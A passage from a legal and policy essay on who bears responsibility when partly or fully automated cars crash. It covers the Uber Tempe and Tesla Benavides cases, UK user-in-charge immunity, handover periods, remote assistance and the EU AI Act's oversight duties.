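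Riad then pleaded no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison. CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail* lists the main terms of his sentence as two years of probation, 90 days of house arrest, 31 days of work service and 100 hours of community service. In December 2023 a court also ordered him to pay the victims' families just over $23,000. One family's lawyer called this "a very small amount of the damages" in Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023).

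Riad had more control over his car than Vasquez had over hers. He chose the speed and the use of a Level 2 system, and the end of a freeway does not appear as suddenly as a pedestrian can at night. His case also shows that checking for hands on the wheel is a weak test of attention, since Tesla's system detected his hands but he did not react as the road changed in front of him.

Widen and Koopman think that prosecutors in both cases relied on the theory that the human was ultimately responsible for driving safely. They consider this consistent with the limited case law, but object that it ignored "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Complacency may have helped to keep both defendants out of prison. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted in The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023), says the law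 has to balance two correct arguments: people should answer for failing to control a two-ton vehicle, and there is no evidence that Riad intended to kill anyone. Intent matters more to sentencing than to attribution, because a driver who kills someone by accident is still the one who did it.

### Supervisors who cannot supervise

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish fears that people in Vasquez's position become what she calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator, who had little real control, absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

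Much of the evidence for this objection comes from research on attention. The NTSB reviewed studies of air traffic control, aviation accidents and simulated industrial plants, and concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring an automated system for failures. They are worse at it when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can make its supervisor less likely to notice when it does fail. The agency had already found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to two crashes involving Level 2 cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. The Tesla drivers who crashed at emergency scenes with their hands on the wheel fit the same pattern. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine completions of the Tempe test route. He finds it inexplicable that the NTSB still named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause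 and Uber's failings only as contributing factors.

The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. But a prosecutor or a newspaper reader can easily take "probable cause" to mean the person to blame.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give a more exact account of what may be missing. In 2018, partly in response to a debate about autonomous weapons, they proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control". The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of its surroundings. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for it. Both conditions are useful for examining the Tempe crash, though neither is a legal test.

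Uber's system failed the tracking condition. Nobody at the company wanted the car to hit people who crossed outside a crosswalk, but the software made no allowance for them until Uber changed it after the crash. The tracing condition leads back to Vasquez, because she knew what her job was and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge of the system as a factor. It also leads back to the people who designed her job, because the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognized the risk that its operators would become complacent.

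Against Elish, one can argue that the supervisor accepted the task and is often the person best placed to prevent the harm. This argument is persuasive for the Tempe crash. Earlier in the same trip, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened, and the NTSB called this a clear example of deliberate distraction. Watching the road would have taken her little effort, and no engineer in an office could have braked the car during the last four seconds.

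The reply is weaker for the preceding months, when Uber was better placed than she was to prevent a crash. About five months before the crash, it cut the operators in each car from two to one. It disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. When Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, reconstructed the crash, a standard Volvo with that feature either avoided a pedestrian dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Uber had installed cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car and used cameras that sent an alert if the operator looked away for several seconds.

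A fair approach would judge the supervisor by what an attentive person in the same seat could have done, and the company by what it did to keep that person attentive. Vasquez has little excuse under the first test, but neither her plea nor Polk's letter settles whether the company did enough to keep her attentive.

### Whom people blame

Jurors may not separate the two questions so clearly. In a study published in 2019, Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues gave almost 5,000 people accounts of fatal crashes involving a primary driver and a secondary driver who was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. Either driver could be a human or a machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* summarizes the results. When the secondary driver wrongly took over and caused the crash, people blamed that driver, human or not. When a human and a machine both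 failed to brake for a pedestrian, people put more of the blame on the human, whichever was the primary driver.

One of the researchers, Iyad Rahwan, suggested that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to excuse the technology and therefore its manufacturer, so regulators might have to compensate. But the experiment does not prove that the respondents were wrong, because a person who could have braked and did not may deserve more blame than a machine that made the same error.

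In 2022 another team tested whether the human's ability to act made a difference. They gave each of five groups of 50 people a different account of a crash. In every account a partly automated car drove without trouble for a long time, then suddenly signalled the driver to take over, and he failed to do so. In one account he had been paying attention. In the other four he had been distracted for seconds or minutes, either by something he chose to do, such as using the entertainment system, or by his mind wandering.

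The participants rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower than an attentive driver's on a 100-point scale, and they saw that a less aware driver was less able to take control. They still held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than the attentive one, and they blamed drivers whose minds wandered about as much as those who deliberately distracted themselves. They rated the manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than the driver, and this rating did not rise as the driver's ability to intervene fell.

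Like prosecutors, many participants reasoned that the driver had chosen to use the system and should have expected it to fail. If jurors think this way, a supervisor with legal authority but no practical opportunity to intervene would have good reason to fear them. But the researchers did not tell participants how badly people supervise automation, and 201 of the 250 had rarely or never driven a partly automated car. A jury that heard from an expert on attention might decide differently. The ratings also measured responsibility in a broad sense, so they are better evidence of how people assign fault than of who they think was driving.

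### Europe's rules for human overseers

The European Union's AI Act regulates human supervision before anything goes wrong. A company that uses an AI system the Act classifies as high-risk must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's provider must design it so that those people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. These requirements cover the supervisor's legal authority and technical means to intervene. Competence and training contribute to a practical opportunity to do so, but they do not guarantee one. For example, a bank might appoint a well-trained credit officer who can reverse any loan refusal its software makes, then send her 400 refusals a day. She would have about a minute for each, so her approval would be weak evidence that she had decided anything. Users who approve an AI agent's tool calls one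 after another can end up in the same position.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Leaseurope (2026), a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the stand-alone uses. Cars fall largely under the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules, and an agent that books flights would not ordinarily count as high-risk.

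When the duties apply, they will make it harder for a company to blame an overseer it never trained or never allowed to say no, but they will not determine whose act a harmful decision was.

### The remote assistant who answered "No"

Driverless taxi companies employ remote assistants who may know exactly what is happening on the road but have no authority to drive. SAE International defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its assistants respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and that the automated driving system can use or reject their advice. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

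On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) notes that five other vehicles also passed the bus and that there was no crash. Its findings are preliminary.

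Under the Texas rules, the system was the vehicle's operator and any ticket would go to the company. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a remote assistant who tells a car the color of a traffic light is completing part of the driving task, not merely advising. Waymo had told a Senate committee that an assistant's information is only "one additional input", and he replies that an accelerator pedal is one too. He suggests that a Waymo car might drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds whenever it asks for help.

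Koopman is right that watching the road is part of driving, and in Austin the assistant did some of the watching. But the assistant could not make the car move. The system decided when to ask and what to ask, and it could reject the answer. If a passenger carelessly tells a driver that the road is clear on the right when it is not, the driver is still the one who pulls out. On the facts known so far, passing the bus was the system's act, although the assistant gave the wrong answer.

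This conclusion depends on whether the system can actually reject advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) found that all seven companies it surveyed claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and it cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this. It would help to know how often the cars reject an assistant's answer, but the companies would not tell Markey even how often assistants intervene. If Waymo's cars almost always followed the advice, the assistant's "No" would look much more like a command.

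Some remote staff can do more than advise. Tesla told Markey that its remote operators can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, which is driving by any sensible definition. Waymo told him that some of its American staff could prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane, but that this had happened only in training, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). If such a car rolled over a cyclist's foot, the person who sent the prompt would have started the movement. Whether they also controlled it would depend on whether they could see the cyclist and stop the car in time.

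## Handover: who is acting while control passes to the human?

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at Level 3, so the person behind the wheel may look away from the road. The car pulls out alongside a truck, detects that the lane ahead is closed and sounds an alarm. The person grabs the wheel, and half a second later the car hits the truck. A test based only on who was driving at the moment of impact would attribute the crash to the person, who could not have prevented it. The same would happen if the system switched off just before impact. But if the alarm sounds in good time and the person keeps watching a film until the car hits a barrier, the test would treat the person as a bystander because the machine was still driving, even though the person could have prevented the crash.

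A transition demand is a system's alarm requesting that the human take over, and the transition period is the time allowed for doing so. A rule for this period has to fix when responsibility passes to the human and cover dangers that the machine created earlier and that cause harm later.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain has legislated on both points, but the rules are not yet in force, so a driver who crashed today could not rely on the protections described below. On 12 June 2026, neither sections 46 to 52 of the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) nor the part under which ministers will authorize self-driving cars had taken effect. The Department for Transport announced in June 2025 that the full Act would apply from the second half of 2027. Both Houses of Parliament must first approve a statement of safety principles. Consultation on a draft closed on 9 September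 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport and Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles closes consultation* (2026). Some other parts of the Act are already in force, including permits for automated passenger services and an extension of the offense of tampering with a vehicle to cover its driving software.

Under section 46, a person is the *user-in-charge* of an authorized vehicle if its self-driving feature is engaged and the person is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the user-in-charge must be awake, in the driving seat, licensed and within the alcohol limit, but need not watch the road. They may not use a mobile phone, but may use the car's built-in screen, which will switch off if the car issues a transition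 demand.

Section 49 is the legal basis for this mixed position. Britain will treat the user-in-charge as the driver for the purposes of every enactment, but will not treat the vehicle's behavior as his doing unless he actually caused it. Florida instead treats the engaged system as the operator.

The Act attributes those maneuvers to the vehicle. If the vehicle does something while its feature is engaged that would be an offense if a person were controlling it, the vehicle "commits a traffic infraction". Software has no guilty mind, so the Act assumes that nobody can prove anything about the hypothetical driver's state of mind. Nobody prosecutes the vehicle. Each authorized vehicle must have an *authorized self-driving entity*, a company or individual with general responsibility for keeping it safe and legal. Regulators will be able to respond to an infraction by varying, suspending or withdrawing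 the vehicle's authorization, and to fine an entity that fails to meet the requirements placed on it.

### When the immunity applies

Section 47 protects the user-in-charge from conviction for offenses arising from the way the vehicle is driven, such as careless driving or speeding. It does not cover drunkenness or a missing license, or determine who compensates an injured person.

The first form applies if someone was the user-in-charge at the time of the act that would be the offense, so it does not protect the person who grabbed the wheel half a second before hitting the truck. The second form covers him. It applies if the act results from something the vehicle did while he was the user-in-charge, unless it also results from his own later driving falling below the standard of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. Neither form depends on a transition demand, so someone who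 takes over unprompted because the car is heading into danger can rely on the second.

A user-in-charge has no immunity in four cases. The first is an act that takes place after a proper transition demand and the end of the transition period. The second is a parking offense, if he voluntarily leaves the vehicle where it stands. The third is unpaid tolls. The fourth is when the feature is engaged outside its authorized places and circumstances because of deliberate interference with the vehicle's equipment, if he interfered with it himself or knew that someone else had.

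The American statutes do not specify who is driving when a system operates outside the conditions it was designed for, but the British tampering exception does. In Britain, a person whose car engages its motorway feature on a country road because of a software fault will keep his immunity unless he caused the error deliberately or knew that somebody else had.

### Ten seconds, four endings

The Act does not set a length for the transition period. Authorization requirements must make it long enough for the user-in-charge to prepare to take control and then take it, and must ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime. Suppose a car with a ten-second transition period is on a motorway and issues a transition demand because of roadworks ahead.

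If the car crashes after six seconds and nobody has taken over, the person is still the user-in-charge and the ten-second period is still running, so he is immune, even if he heard the alarm and kept reading. The car should have been able to drive safely for all ten seconds, so the regulator would want an explanation from the company unless another road user caused the crash.

If the car crashes after 14 seconds and nobody has taken over, the human has lost his immunity, although the software may still be steering. The prosecution must still prove an offense, and the court would judge him as a driver who left the wheel alone after a clear alarm. Careless driving would be an obvious charge. He can regain his immunity if the crash happened because the car failed to deal safely with a human who does not respond, which is a separate authorization requirement. For example, a car that stopped dead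 in the fast lane when he did not respond would probably have breached that requirement.

*He takes over after five seconds, and the car crashes after six because of a choice it made earlier.* Say the car moved into a gap beside a truck at three seconds and left itself no way out. He is now fully the driver, but the second form of immunity protects him if he did what a careful driver could do with one second at the wheel. If he panicked and accelerated into the truck, the court would have to decide whether a careful driver would have done the same. The word "also" in the section means that his own substandard driving removes the immunity even if the car's choice contributed more. A criminal court has to convict or acquit and cannot divide fault by percentages, as a jury in a civil case can.

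*His tampering makes the feature engage on a road where it is not authorized.* He might have fed the car a false location, for instance. He has no immunity, even during the transition period, so he would be exposed to liability even if the car crashed two seconds after the demand.

A possible flaw appears if the third ending is changed so that he takes over at five seconds but the crash comes at eleven, still because of the car's earlier choice. The exception for acts after the transition period contains no words protecting a driver who took over in time. Read literally, it removes his immunity because the period has ended. He would often not need immunity, since someone who has driven carefully for six seconds has not committed careless driving. But some traffic offenses require no carelessness, and for those he could be worse off than a driver whose crash came five seconds sooner. The power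 in section 50 to clarify existing traffic legislation would not obviously fix this, because the problem lies in the new Act.

### Who has to prove what

Under section 51, a defendant who claims immunity must prove that he was the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended. The ordinary standard for a defendant is the balance of probabilities. If he argues instead that the car did not deal safely with his failure to respond, he need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The section does not require him to disprove tampering, so the prosecution presumably has to prove it.

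The difference is sensible, because a driver may know whether he took over but cannot know how the software planned its emergency stop. But proving that a ten-second period had not ended will usually require the car's own records. The Act allows ministers to require companies to collect and share such data, and mentions public authorities and private businesses such as insurers as recipients. An accused driver is neither of these, and would probably have to get the data through the prosecution. If a fire had destroyed the data, the lack of evidence would count against him, as it ordinarily would against a claimant in a case like *Miller v. Averett*.

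Under the Act, if the government withdraws a car's authorization and the user could not reasonably have known, the user's immunity applies as if the withdrawal had not happened.

### The ten-second rule and the German duty

The ten-second figure comes from United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, a Level 3 feature. As the Department for Transport describes it, the system must give the human at least ten seconds to respond, with visible and audible warnings. If the human doesn't respond, the car must perform a *minimal risk maneuver*, bringing itself to a safe stop. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but a 2022 amendment allows some to operate at up to 130 km/h. At that speed a car covers about 360 meters in ten seconds, so the manufacturer needs software that can detect trouble that far ahead or handle it without the human.

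The regulation governs how manufacturers build cars and does not determine who was legally acting when a car crashed. But its minimum handover period has become an international benchmark. A newer draft UN regulation, covering automated driving systems generally, sets no minimum and leaves each manufacturer to justify its own period. In its 2025 call for evidence, the Department asked whether Britain should set a fixed period and whether the rules should vary by situation or user. The government had not responded when the law firm Simmons & Simmons published *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

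Germany has had takeover rules since 2017. Its Road Traffic Act treats a person who activates a Level 3 function as the driver even while the system is steering. Under section 1b, the driver may turn his attention away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to resume control without undue delay when the system prompts him. He must also resume control without a prompt if the conditions for using the system obviously no longer exist. According to Bergmann's (2026) lecture slides on liability for autonomous vehicles, the KBA, the federal motor transport authority, says a non-driver can become a driver in ten seconds.

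British and German law would treat the crash at six seconds differently. The British user-in-charge is immune until the period ends, however slow he is. A German driver who heard the alarm and could safely have taken over at three seconds might have breached his duty by waiting. German law also expects him to notice some problems for himself, which the British scheme does not. The German approach is fairer to other road users when a driver is slow to take over, but it leaves him much less certain when he can safely look away.

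German law requires cars to store data whenever control changes hands or the system asks for a takeover, which makes these disputes easier to decide. It also keeps the vehicle's owner strictly liable, so an injured person need not wait to find out who was in control. Japan has a similar arrangement. Freshfields, a law firm, thinks that a Level 3 driver who had a warning and a chance to take over has probably breached the duty of care, but the victim can also bring a claim under a stricter compensation statute.

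### How long people take

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton tested takeovers in which nothing was wrong. According to EE World, 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task, and the automation prompted them to take control at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. They took about 2 to 26 seconds to respond without the task (median about 4.5) and about 3 to 21 seconds with it (median about 6).

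Most of these responses would fit comfortably within ten seconds, but the slowest would not. Other studies have suggested that about seven seconds may be enough for a safe takeover. The longest times may be too long, since nobody in the simulator had any reason to hurry. But the short times also make drivers look faster than they might otherwise be, because the participants were expecting a request at least every 45 seconds and nobody was older than 52. A driver who has watched a film for an hour without interruption may well be slower.

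Response times also measure when a person takes control, which may be before they understand what is happening on the road. Someone can have both hands on the wheel at four seconds and still not know that there is a motorcycle in the next lane. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* puts response times in the tens of seconds for complex situations that need thought as well as reflexes. Research on real roads has also found drivers confused about which mode their car is in after a Level 3 system hands back control.

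Widen and Koopman also point out, in their JURIST commentary on criminal law, that the car may already be in a position from which nobody could recover when it issues the demand. Giving the driver more time would not help much then, because there is no way out. The second form of British immunity deals with this better than a transition period of any length, because it depends on what the vehicle did and how the human then drove.

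A fixed minimum handover time still makes sense as a duty on manufacturers, because it gives engineers a target that can be checked against the car's log. It works less well as the point after which the human can be held responsible, because some careful people will need longer. The best defense of using it that way is the minimal risk maneuver, in which the car stops safely if nobody responds. Courts would then rarely have to decide whether twelve seconds was too long. But this defense depends on the stop being safe, and a car that stops in a live motorway lane may not be.

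### Widen and Koopman's proposal for American states

Britain's rules concern crimes, while Widen and Koopman have written a scheme for American compensation claims. Widen and Koopman (2024), *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle*, proposes that a court could find a legal fiction, the "Computer Driver", negligent whenever it drove with less care than an attentive and unimpaired human would have shown in similar circumstances. Koopman (2023), *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, explains that the manufacturer, rather than the software, would be responsible because it is the one that needs an incentive to make the system safe. An injured person could then bring an ordinary negligence claim for an ordinary crash, without having to prove a product defect.

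Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, sort driving into four modes:

- *Conventional*: the human drives.
- *Supervisory*: the computer drives while the human watches, as at Level 2.
- *Autonomous*: the computer drives and the human need not watch.
- *Testing*: the vehicle is on trial, as Uber's was in Tempe.

Transition rules determine whether the computer driver or the human driver has primary responsibility for avoiding harm as the vehicle changes modes. During a defined part of the takeover period, the law does not allow a jury to find the human at fault. After that, a jury can find that he was careless. Two further rules matter most when the human is supervising. One requires effective driver monitoring, and the other requires the human to intervene when he could reasonably be expected to know that he should.

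They would limit findings of human fault because of how those findings affect compensation. A manufacturer can nearly always point to something the human might have done sooner, especially when the interaction is complicated. If courts accepted such arguments freely, the system's complexity would protect the company that designed it. Suppose a car in autonomous mode injures its occupant, who loses $200,000, and a jury decides that he was 60 percent to blame for reacting too slowly. In some states he would recover $80,000, and in the many that bar a claimant who is mostly at fault he would recover nothing. If the crash fell within the protected period, he could recover the full amount, even if the computer drove no worse than a careless human.

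The drawback of a fixed period is that it protects everyone in it, including a driver who was looking at the road, saw a child step out two seconds in and did not brake. That seems acceptable in a claim against the manufacturer, whose car should also have braked. Earlier experiments with crash stories found that jurors tend to blame the human more than the machine when both fail, which is a strong argument for not leaving the whole question to them. A fixed period would be harder to justify in a criminal trial, where the prosecution would already have to prove a blameworthy failure beyond reasonable doubt.

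### What the makers promise

Without legislation, drivers have to rely on what manufacturers offer. Mercedes-Benz and BMW have both equipped cars with Level 3 systems. In March 2022 Mercedes said it would take legal responsibility for accidents caused by a fault in its system, Drive Pilot, while the system was engaged. *Mercedes to be Responsible for Crashes Involving Drive Pilot System* (Hope, 2022) describes this as the first such commitment by a car manufacturer. Some press reports overstated it as a promise of full responsibility whenever the system was active. Lawyers writing in Carrier Management (2022) called the commitment's effect on American consumers and insurers "practically illusory".

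According to *Mercedes to accept legal responsibility for accidents involving self-driving cars*, the company accepts less responsibility than the headlines suggest. Drive Pilot gives a ten-second warning before it disengages, for example at roadworks or a tunnel. Mercedes's responsibility ends when the driver takes control. It does not cover a crash that happens because the driver failed to take over in time, or a driver's breach of his own duty of care.

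Mercedes may not have promised even that much in America. In July 2023 Koopman told a congressional subcommittee (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*) that one company was telling customers they could play video games on the dashboard of a forthcoming car but would not commit to being responsible for a crash while they played. He did not name the company, but the passage links to an Automotive News article on legal questions about Drive Pilot, so he evidently meant Mercedes.

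A manufacturer's promise to pay also does not protect the driver from prosecution. Widen and Koopman point out that a manufacturer cannot change criminal law through an owner's manual, and that an American court can hold a Level 3 driver responsible while the automation is engaged, much as prosecutors tried to do with Vasquez and Riad. The European Union had a similar gap in 2023, when Gless and Ligeti observed in *Regulating Driving Automation in the European Union* that criminal liability played no role in its initiatives on automated driving.

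These protections differ most in the case where the driver takes over at five seconds and the crash comes at six. Once in force, the British Act would protect a driver who did his best in that one second. On the reported terms, Mercedes's commitment would have ended one second before impact, although its car had chosen the gap beside the truck.

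## Foreseeable override: when the human's intervention does not end the maker's responsibility

Mercedes's commitment ends when the driver takes control, but a court hearing an injured person's claim does not have to end the manufacturer's responsibility at that point. The driver's conduct may have been a foreseeable override, which the manufacturer should have expected and designed for.

A foreseeable override can be an act, such as pressing the accelerator while the software steers, or an omission, such as looking at a phone when the driver should be watching the road. The manufacturer will usually argue that the driver's conduct was a superseding cause. That defense fails if the manufacturer should have foreseen the conduct. The driver remains at fault, and a jury can divide the blame between them.

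Losing the defense does not make the manufacturer liable, because the claimant still has to prove that a defect or carelessness contributed to the harm. A company that sells kitchen knives can foresee that cooks will cut themselves, but it owes them nothing if the knives are sound. In Florida, foreseeable misuse also helps determine whether a product is defective, because one of the state's tests is whether the product performs as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in any use the maker could reasonably foresee. Florida courts add that a manufacturer does not insure against every foreseeable accident.

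### The crash on Card Sound Road

The leading case on overriding a partly automated car is *Benavides v. Tesla*. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims a jury could hear. Her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what the two sides agreed on and disputed.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The road is rural, two-lane and mostly unlit, and Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph on roads of that kind. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. He never pressed the pedal more than 20 percent of the way down, and the software kept steering, as Tesla had designed it to. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display showed a message that cruise control would not brake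 while he was overriding it.

Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it gave no audible alert and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot aborted and showed a visual alert that gave no reason. The car went through the intersection and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

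Nobody disputed that McGee was the driver. He told the police, "I was driving. I dropped my phone and looked down." Both sides accepted that the operator of a Level 2 car is in control of it and must obey traffic laws, and that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Even the plaintiffs' expert conceded that McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds. McGee's pedals worked, and if he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. If control authority decided liability, these facts would have defeated the claim against Tesla.

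The two sides disputed how much McGee had overridden. Tesla said that by pressing the pedal he had disabled automatic braking as well as the 45 mph limit, while the plaintiffs said that Autopilot was still controlling the car. Tesla added that it had designed its emergency systems to avoid a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not the side of a parked one. Its expert tested 2019 Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo cars to show that no car of that year would have prevented the crash. Judge Bloom let the jury hear about the expert's night tests, which resembled the crash, and left the braking dispute to the jury.

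### Twenty-three strikeouts

Autopilot monitored a driver's attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. If the driver ignored repeated warnings, Autosteer switched off for the rest of that drive, which counted as a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He got around them by pulling over, shifting into Park and then back into Drive, which the car treated as the start of a new drive. On average he reset the system within two and a half minutes. On the day of the crash he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from a second.

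Tesla also had more general reasons to expect misuse. After investigating a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect whether the driver was paying attention. It sent the recommendations to six carmakers, and Tesla did not respond. Tesla's manual said Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. General Motors already restricted its system to suitable roads, and one of Tesla's experts accepted that Tesla could have done the same.

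Evidence that some drivers will misuse a system proves little by itself, since some people misuse almost every product. The log is stronger evidence because it concerned McGee. Tesla could hardly call his inattention extraordinary when its own car had recorded it about once every commute. The log does not prove that anyone at Tesla had read it, but the software was already issuing strikeouts, so Tesla could have programmed it to automatically impose a longer lockout on a driver who kept receiving them. Tesla later introduced a one-week suspension.

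This could punish a company for keeping good records, since a manufacturer that recorded nothing might be safer from lawsuits. But a manufacturer that stopped monitoring its drivers would invite the claim that its monitoring was defective, and the federal recommendations would still show that it knew about the problem in general. The manufacturer could also have responded to the log at little expense, by imposing a penalty that drivers could not cancel by stopping at the roadside.

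### Why McGee was not the only cause

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to end the case, arguing that McGee's negligence was the sole cause of the injuries. It relied on concessions by the plaintiffs' experts that drivers of every kind of car reach for their phones, that people run that stop sign without Autopilot, that McGee could have hit the Tahoe in an ordinary car, and that disabling Autopilot would not have stopped him from pressing the accelerator.

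Judge Bloom answered that an injury can have several proximate causes, meaning causes close enough to it for the law to count. Under Florida law a defect need not be the only or main cause, as long as it was more likely than not a substantial factor. McGee had admitted that he was responsible for driving safely and that he had failed to do so. But he had also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to avoid a collision, so his admission did not prove that he alone was responsible.

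The plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, including McGee, and that Tesla had increased the danger by letting people use it on unsuitable roads without training. The judge wrote that McGee would probably have been paying more attention if Tesla had reduced those "foreseeable dangers". The plaintiffs did not have to rule out the possibility that he would have dropped his phone and crashed anyway.

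This reasoning rests on there being more than one cause, not on a ruling about superseding cause. The plaintiffs did address superseding cause, arguing that McGee's negligence could relieve Tesla of responsibility only if his reliance on Autopilot had been "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre". The judge did not adopt the phrase, but she treated driver inattention as a danger that Tesla could foresee and should have reduced.

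The plaintiffs' case was weakest on the strikeouts. Their engineering expert, Alan Moore, thought a one-week lockout after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla replied that longer lockouts would have changed when the later strikeouts happened, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been available on the day of the crash. The judge saw no inconsistency in Moore's view, reasoning that McGee would either have become more careful or have kept misusing the system and probably lost access to it.

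Third, McGee might have become careful enough to avoid strikeouts and still have reached for the phone that night. According to Tesla, the car detected his hands on the wheel during the last 20 seconds, so reaching down might not have triggered a warning.

The argument about roads is stronger, because a restriction to highways would have switched Autosteer off on Card Sound Road regardless of McGee's habits. He might still have dropped his phone, but having to steer would have given him a strong reason to look up.

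The judge dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because there was no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. He also dismissed the misrepresentation claim because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla told them. That left the claims that Tesla had designed Autopilot defectively and had failed to warn about its dangers, along with a request for punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim.

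### The verdict and Tesla's earlier wins

In August 2025 the jury found for the plaintiffs. It decided that a defect and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) explains. It put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla.

Tesla owed about $243 million. Insurance Journal lists $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages for them to share. The compensation is Tesla's one-third share of a total loss of roughly $129 million, and McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. His override therefore reduced the compensation Tesla owed by two-thirds but did not eliminate it.

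According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla had not faced a significant finding of liability in a litigated Autopilot case when the trial began. Earlier suits over Tesla's driving software had ended without a trial, according to Insurance Journal, except for two that Tesla won before California juries in 2023.

In the first, Justine Hsu said that her Model S had swerved into a curb while on Autopilot and that the airbag had injured her face. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury found that neither Autopilot nor the airbag had failed to perform safely, and awarded her nothing. Jurors said afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not drive itself, and they blamed driver distraction.

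The second case, *Molander v. Tesla*, arose from a 2019 crash in which Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at about 65 mph and hit a tree. Lee died, and his two passengers were severely injured. The plaintiffs said that Autopilot had steered the car off the road. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. In October 2023 a Riverside jury decided by nine votes to three that the car had no manufacturing defect.

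Neither verdict established that a driver's carelessness ends the maker's responsibility. The Riverside jury rejected a manufacturing defect claim, and Judge Bloom later dismissed the same kind of claim in *Benavides* for lack of evidence. Hsu's case comes closer to establishing the point, because the jurors thought she had stopped supervising the car. But Hsu was suing over her own injuries, and she was the person Tesla had warned. Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing beside a parked car and had never agreed to supervise anything. A warning to the driver is a much stronger defense against the driver's own claim than against claims by the people he hits. The Florida jury could blame McGee for most of the harm and still require Tesla to compensate his victims for its share.

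### The argument on appeal

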